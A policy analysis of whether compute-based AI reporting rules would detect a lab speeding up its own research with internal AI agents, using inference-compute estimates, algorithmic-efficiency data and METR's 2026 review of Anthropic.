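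An average of 50 tokens a second is probably too high. Anthropic also said that its monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the same 30,000 agents made them, each made one about every 80 seconds. At 50 tokens a second, each decision would have taken 4,000 tokens, or several pages of text. Many decisions are short commands, and agents spend part of their time waiting for software to finish. An average of 400 tokens per decision would mean five tokens a second and a total of 4.7 × 10^24.

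The compute per token is harder to estimate because labs do not publish the size of their leading models. A small, efficient model might need 10^11 FLOP per token, and a very large one 10^13.

The largest uncertainty is the compute used for reading, which the first calculation leaves out. Before each decision, the model needs the full history of the job, which might come to 100,000 tokens. Processing all of it afresh takes 10^17 FLOP, 25 times as much as writing 4,000 tokens. Over the 12 billion decisions that agents would make in a year at August's rate, this would add 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. In practice, engineers usually store (or "cache") the results of earlier reading so that the chips process only the new text. If each decision added 2,000 new tokens, reading would take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

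| Assumptions | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|
| 30,000 agents, 50 tokens a second, 10^12 FLOP a token | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| The same, but 5 tokens a second or 10^11 FLOP a token | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| The same, but 300,000 agents or 10^13 FLOP a token | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| First row, plus reading 2,000 new tokens per decision | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| First row, plus reading 100,000 tokens afresh per decision | 1.2 × 10^27 |

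The estimates range from one-twentieth of the compute in a threshold training run to twelve times that amount. None would trigger a report, because all of the compute is used for inference. A simple fix, such as applying the 10^26 threshold to internal inference, might fail because Anthropic's agents would stay below it under the first row's assumptions.

FLOP counts also understate how much of a lab's hardware the agents occupy. Chips doing inference spend much of their time moving data, so they perform fewer operations per hour. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in inference-heavy reinforcement learning. A cluster at the threshold in Biden's order would need 33 days for a 10^26 FLOP run at 35% of its top speed. At 10%, it would need about 55 days for the agents' 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The agents would therefore use more chip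 time than the reportable run, though they perform less than half as many operations.

The number is also growing fast. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) fits a trend to the value of researchers' usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's figures are consistent with monthly doubling, as the median researcher used just over $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, since they include a profit margin and vary by model. But if the compute used by Anthropic's agents in the first row grew at that pace, its yearly rate would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over a month.

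### How much faster does the research go?

Heavy use of agents does not prove faster research, since a lab could spend a lot on agents whose work nobody needs. OpenAI tried to measure the value of its coding agents by asking 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep them. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If these answers are right, an official who monitors only training compute would miss a gain worth that much to the lab. However, the answers are opinions from people who have come to rely on the tools.

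The number of experiments is a more direct sign of faster research. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter in August were the highest since it began counting in January 2025. It added that its available compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Agents have also become better at the routine parts of research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

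Researchers disagree about how much a lab's overall progress speeds up when its staff become more productive. A researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments, and the number of chips limits how many can run. Anthropic estimated that its models would need to raise staff productivity roughly ten times further before overall progress doubled. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, doubts that Mythos Preview had made employees four times as productive. But it thinks that a lab whose staff worked 40 times faster would far more than double its progress, and guesses that five times faster would be enough to double it.

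An official using Anthropic's conversion would expect a fourfold gain in staff productivity to barely change the overall pace of progress, while one using Redwood's would expect it to bring a lab close to doubling that pace. In its review, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's faster progress, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a news report on NewsBreak.

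### Research on internal deployment

Stix and colleagues warned of this blind spot in April 2025. They expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. They argue that AI researchers are among a lab's scarcest and most expensive workers, so automating their work gives the leading company a growing lead. That company may then prefer to cut back on selling its best model, because customers would share the advantage.

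They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU, and were fairly hopeful about the wording. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use. They recommend that companies set up a board to oversee internal deployment and give selected government agencies a description of each system's capabilities and safeguards before staff begin using it. Officials would then hear about a model when it could start to speed up research, even if no customer ever used it. However, these recommendations to companies are not binding.

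Kwon and Casper, writing nine months later, are less hopeful because wider wording solves only one of the three problems they identify, which is that it is often unclear whether a duty applies to internal use at all. Their starkest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. It would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but its enforcement applies only once a company releases a system to outsiders.

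Another problem is that rules assess a system at fixed moments, while an internal system changes all the time. A company has reasons to keep each version of a model it sells stable for customers, but its engineers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. Fixed assessments are even worse at tracking research speed, because a lab can run many more agents without changing the model.

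The last problem is that internal models, unlike public ones, leave no traces that outsiders can follow, such as user complaints, independent tests and press coverage. Officials therefore have to rely on what the company discloses, and they may need to know about a system before they can ask about it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. New York's law requires large developers to register, which Kwon and Casper consider an improvement, but the register will list companies, not the systems they use.

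Neither work measures how much internal deployment speeds up research. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about how companies use their internal systems, and Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts. They argue that governments could miss an acceleration. Evidence that one is under way has to come from the labs' own figures.

### Would an authority already know about the model?

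Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. The model was a strong research tool. METR found that it could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR could measure. If research was running at twice its earlier pace, those six weeks would have produced as much progress as twelve weeks did before. Quarterly summaries to California could have missed the whole period if one was due just before internal use began and the next after the announcement. If Anthropic was already running 30,000 agents in February, they would have used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP over the six weeks under the starting assumptions above. Even if inference counted toward the EU threshold, that would be only half of it.

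A good counterargument is that the models that do the most research are usually a lab's largest, and training them takes enough compute to pass a threshold. An authority with a working notification rule may therefore know about the model before any agent uses it. If Mythos Preview's training exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic planned from the start to sell it in Europe, the Commission should have received a notice before pre-training began. On that view, inference hardly needs its own threshold, because every powerful agent runs on a model whose training was reportable.

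The reply is strongest against Kwon and Casper's worry that officials won't know where to look. A notice names the company and the model, and the Commission can then ask about internal use if it can tie its questions to a duty under the Act. The reply is weaker in the United States, where Biden's order has been revoked and California does not require companies to report that a model has passed its threshold.

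Even when the Commission receives a notice, it contains only the date and size of one training effort. A lab might train a model in the spring, run ten agents on it in the summer and 30,000 by winter, and the Commission would have the same notice throughout. The Commission would know that the lab had a model capable of research, but not that the model had begun doing the lab's research.

The reply also depends on a lab's agents running on a large model of its own. Some may run on small distilled models, and others may come from a competitor. A company building its first large model can rent agents from an established lab, which counts the work as ordinary service to a customer. The established lab would have notified the Commission of the model behind the agents, but the company whose research was speeding up might not yet have trained anything large enough to report.

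## Can a lab advance without its reported training compute showing it?

Even if a lab reports the training compute of every model accurately and on time, an official could misjudge the lab's pace from those figures, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. Labs also divide their training among many runs, models and sites, and the rules cover only some of that work.

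### How quickly methods improve

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models (those anyone can download) after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

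Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. They assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how strongly the score responds to more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, using three generations of its Llama series. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of

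e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated yearly gain is very sensitive to k. It is fourfold using k from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using k from Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

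*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives far higher numbers. Its weighted average over several levels of capability is a 60-fold gain a year, and the median is 16-fold. These numbers measure how quickly developers learn to match existing capabilities with less compute. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people in the field believe that the developers of those models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looks remarkably efficient.

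An official can learn little from that about how fast the best lab's own methods are improving. A three- to sixfold improvement per year is a fair central range, though the evidence does not rule out much lower or higher rates.

Progress may also come in a few large steps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. One very good year may therefore come from a single discovery, with no lasting change in the pace of research.

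### A better model from a smaller run

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until then, each whole-numbered generation had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

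Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to better post-training. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and extra post-training became far more productive. To illustrate, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model. If cost is proportional to the number of operations, the lab's reported training compute would fall by a factor of about nine.

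OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks the company ran short of time, because testing post-training methods on a large model is slow and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. The compute used to train OpenAI's flagship model fell from 2024 to 2025, but the company's total compute did not, and its projected research and development spending nearly doubled.

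On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gain about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the difference is about a year of progress at the frontier. Measuring from GPT-4.5 makes OpenAI's progress look larger than it was, since its earlier reasoning model o1 already scored 2.28. Even so, an official who judged OpenAI by the training compute of its flagship models would have seen that compute fall as the models improved.

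GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of these, OpenAI's o3, scores 0.91 higher than GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 225 when k is 0.168. If physical compute accounted for less than a factor of three, better methods accounted for at least a factor of 75 in about two years.

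Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Labs were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further increases would then take as much compute as increases in pre-training. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. An official following the notices would then see reported compute fall and then jump, even if the models had improved steadily.

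### The same report at two speeds

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a lab's largest run grows at that rate and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. If AI agents help its researchers find better methods and efficiency grows ninefold instead, effective compute grows 5 × 9 = 45 times a year, while the training compute the lab reports still grows fivefold.

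| Growth over one year | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 times | 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 9 times |
| Effective compute | 15 times | 45 times |
| Doublings of effective compute | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| **Growth visible in a compute report** | 5 times | 5 times |

The lab on the right is moving about 1.4 times as fast as the lab on the left, not three times, because capability rises with the number of doublings. It gets as far in about 17 months as the other lab does in two years. Their compute reports would be identical throughout. The Indian Express reports that METR found a similar pattern at Anthropic, where faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but METR had to work inside the company to establish this.

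A compute figure would still help an official who also had test scores. The official could take F from the notices and C from the scores, then solve Ho and colleagues' equation for b to see whether methods are improving faster than before. When Anthropic's results jumped in 2026, Todd had to guess the size of its new model, Mythos, from its price, which was about five times higher. With a reported FLOP total, he could have said how much of the jump came from a bigger run.

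The wide uncertainty over efficiency is less of a problem when comparing two years than when judging one. Both three and nine fall well within the range of Ho and colleagues' estimates, so nobody could tell with confidence from a single year which lab in the table had AI help. But much of the uncertainty comes from k, and an official who used the same wrong value of k two years in a row would misjudge the level in both years and still see the increase.

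The scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, they found that progress across the industry became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common. The labs' own use of AI is unlikely to have caused a change that early, so even if a rise in efficiency were measured well, an official would still have to work out its cause.

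FLOP counts also miss some hardware improvements. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November 2026 list of its findings, estimates that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute grew 2.6 times. The larger figure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model can produce text. A lab that bought the latest chips could therefore run many more agents than its growth in FLOP would suggest.

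### Many runs and many models

Labs routinely train families of models, with small ones alongside the flagship. Because the rules count each model's compute separately, a lab could in principle do most of its training on medium-sized models and have little to report.

Training compute spent on smaller released models seems to have been a minor gap in reporting. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, calculated that about 90% of the training compute for well-known 2023 models went to those within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 8.6% went to models between ten and a hundred times smaller than Gemini Ultra. A threshold somewhat below the frontier would therefore have covered most of the training compute for released models. The bigger gap is the compute that labs use for other purposes. For their forecasts,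 Kumar and Manning assume that training released models takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and only 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses.

A single model may also have several separately trained parts. In model merging, engineers copy a base model, fine-tune each copy on different material, such as mathematics or programming, and combine the copies into one model that should have all the skills. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as mainly a post-training technique. The European total should include the work on every copy, since all of it contributes to the merged model, and California's wording on later fine-tuning seems to have the same effect. A merged model should therefore not have a lower total than one trained in sequence.

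When a lab distils a large model into a smaller one, the smaller model's compute total leaves out the compute that trained the larger one. Labs have ordinary commercial reasons to distil, since smaller models answer faster and cost less to serve. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's training. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency calculations because the compute in the final run may not reflect everything that made such a model capable. An official who compared a lab's distilled models from year to year without correcting for this would see an efficiency gain that came partly from the larger models' training.

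### One model trained in several places

A lab can also train one model at several sites. Usually, each group of chips has a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the groups average their corrections to keep the copies identical, which requires very fast links. Over home internet connections, exchanging one round of corrections for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The model's training took about 235,000 rounds, so it would take about 5,000 years over those connections.

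DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each group trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The system then calculates how each copy has changed from the shared starting point and uses the average change to update the shared model. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold but slightly lowers the model's quality.

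The compute needed to train a model grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so a lab would need 1.5 times as much to get the same model. By simple extrapolation, a lab using 10,000 groups would need six times as much.

The largest models that developers had trained over the internet by December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models of the time. One was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. The compute used in such projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, these projects would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this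 decade.

Other projects report models with more parameters, though not necessarily more compute. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second network. *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, published by TAO Daily, a site that promotes such projects, claims a 100-billion-parameter run on 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of ordinary training. Even at full speed, those chips would need 21 years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

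Large labs have a different reason to spread training across sites, since one site may not have enough chips or power. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company had to train GPT-4.5 on multiple clusters because no single one had enough compute (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

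The most relevant work for a large lab is Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Its method lets each group of chips run at its own speed and send updates to a central program, which doesn't wait for late or broken groups. With eight groups, the resulting models matched the quality of ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of hardware failures in a system with 1.2 million chips, the method kept 88% of the computing time useful, against 58% for ordinary training. These results are encouraging, but the models were much smaller than a frontier lab's, and the actual experiments ran on thousands of chips.

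A rule based on training compute counts every operation wherever it happens, so spreading a run over several sites does not hide it. If spreading the run wastes compute, the lab will report a larger number for the same model. Distribution matters more for rules based on clusters, such as the one in Biden's order.

Spare chips can also shorten a training run without changing its total compute. Google DeepMind (2026) presents its training method as a way to use any spare chips, wherever they are. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues let extra groups of chips join and leave during training, as they might when customer demand falls at night. With the most extra capacity, the run finished in 62% of the usual time with the same number of operations. A lab that trained its models this way could start work on each successor sooner without changing the FLOP figure it reports.

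### When every leading model crosses the threshold

A threshold also loses value as a signal when too many models exceed it. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. They forecast the counts for the end of 2028, assuming that AI compute grows about fourfold a year and that developers keep dividing it among large and small models much as they have.

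| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP (Biden's order, California) | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The median forecast is that about three new models a month would pass the European threshold between those dates. This could be too low because the underlying database includes only notable models. It could also be too high for the EU because the forecast counts models released only elsewhere, such as in China.

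When only two models in the world exceeded 10^26 FLOP, officials would have learned from a report of a third that its lab had joined a very small group. If every flagship model passes the threshold, officials can predict each crossing and learn almost nothing from it. The size of the run may still be informative. The Commission could tell a model of 6 × 10^25 FLOP from one of 6 × 10^26, because its notices include the figure, but California could not.

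One solution is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that each year through 2028, 14 to 16 new models will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, so a regulator could plan its staffing around that number. But a relative threshold rises with the largest run, so if every lab's training runs started growing twice as fast, the number of reports might hardly change. To notice the speedup, officials would have to watch how fast the threshold was rising.

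### Thresholds as a first filter

In a 2024 paper, machine learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk. She also warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete, according to Heim and Koessler's summary of both points. The GPT-5 case supports her warning, since a lab got a better model from less compute the following year.

Heim and Koessler concede that some small models may be dangerous and some large ones harmless, and that better methods will weaken the link between a given threshold and a level of risk. But they argue that Hooker's paper misrepresents what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look, and officials should then base safeguards on tests of what each model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise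 treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and calls for a way to update it.

It's unclear whether an update should raise or lower the compute threshold. Better methods let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. They also let smaller companies train models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if those models turn out to pose little risk.

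Much of the defence depends on how quickly methods improve, since Heim and Koessler expect thresholds to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in just over two years. If AI help makes efficiency grow ninefold a year, the same fall takes about 13 months. The European threshold dates from 2023. If efficiency triples every year from then, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need only 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, less than the largest of the internet runs described above.

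That calculation probably exaggerates the gain, because new methods seem to help less at small scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that for runs of about 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better methods might yield only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for language models overall. A small developer could not expect to match a frontier lab's result with 1/27 of its compute.

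In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They also reported that post-training could improve a model as much as using five to 20 times the training compute. Under those conditions, a lab could make a very large gain while its reported total barely changed, whether or not the regulator counted post-training. Labs now do far more reinforcement learning, so whether to count post-training matters more, and the European approach of including it seems better.

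A compute threshold can still be useful as a first filter, because it can lead officials to the right companies even if it measures capability badly. Heim and Koessler would then evaluate the model that crossed the threshold. But if a lab is speeding up its own research, officials would also have to examine how it made that model and why the next one is arriving sooner.

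## How did outsiders learn that Anthropic's research had sped up?

The public learned from METR that Anthropic appears to have sped up its research with its own AI in 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data, though no law required it to. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. The case offers a test of the reporting rules, and as far as anyone outside government can tell, no compute report pointed to the same conclusion.

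### How METR measured the pace

METR's main estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress is based on how fast the scores of the company's best models rose on an index. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's models gained about as much in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025, METR wrote in a passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

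METR's overall conclusion is a judgement based partly on evidence the public cannot see. Its staff think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, the lab would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, because of other causes. METR thinks those other causes mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

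The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with that model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

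### What METR saw that no compute rule collects

METR listed the main kinds of evidence it received:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them;
- historical data on algorithmic efficiency, in both pre-training and reinforcement learning;
- training compute in several areas;
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances;
- spending over time on inference for AI agents;
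- lines of code and proposed code changes, for the company and for some research teams;
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI sped up their team;
- internal documents on research that AI had done by itself;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Training compute is the only item on this list that the American, European and Californian rules cover, and only the European notice has to include a figure for it. METR used the training compute data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

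This is the most direct evidence so far of what a compute report would have shown. An official with an exact compute figure for every Anthropic model since 2024 would have seen little or no sign of a change. Benchmark scores would have helped, but the most informative ones came from models Anthropic had not released.

The other items on the list would have been more useful to an official. Spending on agent inference would show how heavily the lab relied on AI, and the efficiency data would show whether its methods were improving faster. METR still needed people to explain the numbers. It worked closely with the two Anthropic researchers who it thought knew the most about measuring the acceleration, and it revised its understanding of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail.

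### How far to trust the estimate

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

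Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other labs how to speed up. The second reason has some merit, since publishing those details could make the problem worse. But readers may need the same details to judge the risk. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees broader access, under a separate arrangement that lets METR publicly challenge redactions.

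The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR cautioned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A lab that falls behind and then catches up will look as if it is accelerating, even if it only draws level with its rivals. Including the rivals should reduce that effect. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made Anthropic about a third faster, rather than nearly twice as fast.

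Most tasks in the index have answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain on messier work. It could also understate what is happening if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about that.

Employees gave far larger numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same factor. If both the polls and METR's estimate were right, a twelvefold productivity gain accompanied a doubling of the pace. Twelvefold is closer to the fivefold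 gain that Redwood Research guessed would be enough than to the roughly fortyfold gain that Anthropic's own conversion implied.

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR therefore does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. The evidence makes a real acceleration likely, but its size is much less certain than "1.9" suggests.

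### Did spending on compute drive the gains?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI, described the sceptics' case in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The critics he mentions include David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They say the public report lacks rigour, largely because of the redactions. They also say Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. All three work for Anthropic's competitors, though each was giving a personal view.

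METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Ball argues that a lab's software engineering, experiment design, synthetic data and analysis run on inference compute. He notes that every frontier lab has expanded this enormously since METR's baseline period. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agent inference and looked for limits on experiment compute. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how well METR separated the effect of AI from the effect of more chips.

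Ball and METR could both be right. An agent needs a capable model and chips to run on. If Anthropic rented more chips and used them to run agents, AI did the extra research and the spending on chips made it possible. This would still be internal acceleration, except for whatever the lab would have gained by giving the same chips to human researchers for their experiments. Ball accepts that AI is helping to improve AI at a large and growing scale, and doubts only that AI has begun to plan and build its successors by itself.

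The sceptics' explanation is more hopeful for a regulator, because compute purchases are easier to observe than better methods. If a lab's total compute has been tripling every year, and progress depends on the number of doublings, its compute would have to grow ninefold in a year to contribute twice as much. Three annual reports from a lab that kept tripling its compute would show totals of 1, 3 and 9 units. The accelerating lab would report 1, 3 and 27, a difference an official could hardly miss.

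An official might still misread a company's total compute, because customers use compute too. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its customers almost certainly needed many more chips as well. Without a breakdown, a report of total compute might have shown that something was happening at Anthropic, but not that research was the reason.

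Investors already have a rough version of such a report in Anthropic's October S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed that it would spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business over terms extending into 2029. The SpaceX deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. thezvi puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

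These are promises to spend money, mostly in the future, and they do not show what the chips will be used for. The timing also fits the sceptics' argument poorly. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster after October 2025, but the Amazon commitment starts in May 2026 and the SpaceX agreements date from that month or later. These deals therefore cannot explain the first months of the acceleration, though Anthropic may have expanded its compute through other deals in the meantime.

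### What the public knew before November

METR's assessment followed a series of partial disclosures in 2026.

| Date | Disclosure | Why it became public |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report, which METR then reviewed | Anthropic's own safety policy |
| April | Benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement of a new model |
| August | A further risk report | Anthropic's own safety policy |
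| September | Index of how much research AI leads | Anthropic's choice |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Release of a new model |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Release of a new model |
| Days before METR's assessment | Amended share-offering filing | Securities law |

No compute rule required any of these disclosures to include an estimate of the speed of research. The system cards come closest to being required, because California's rule on transparency reports may oblige Anthropic to publish something similar, but Anthropic was already publishing them before the law existed.

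The February risk report shows how little a company's summary can prove. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, so readers of the report could not see what the monitoring found.

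The public got a real clue in April. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only about one point above it. Opus 4.7 was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its score showed little about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving, though some readers took it as a sign that the pace had not changed. With only one model far above the line, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had made a single leap or had started to move faster.

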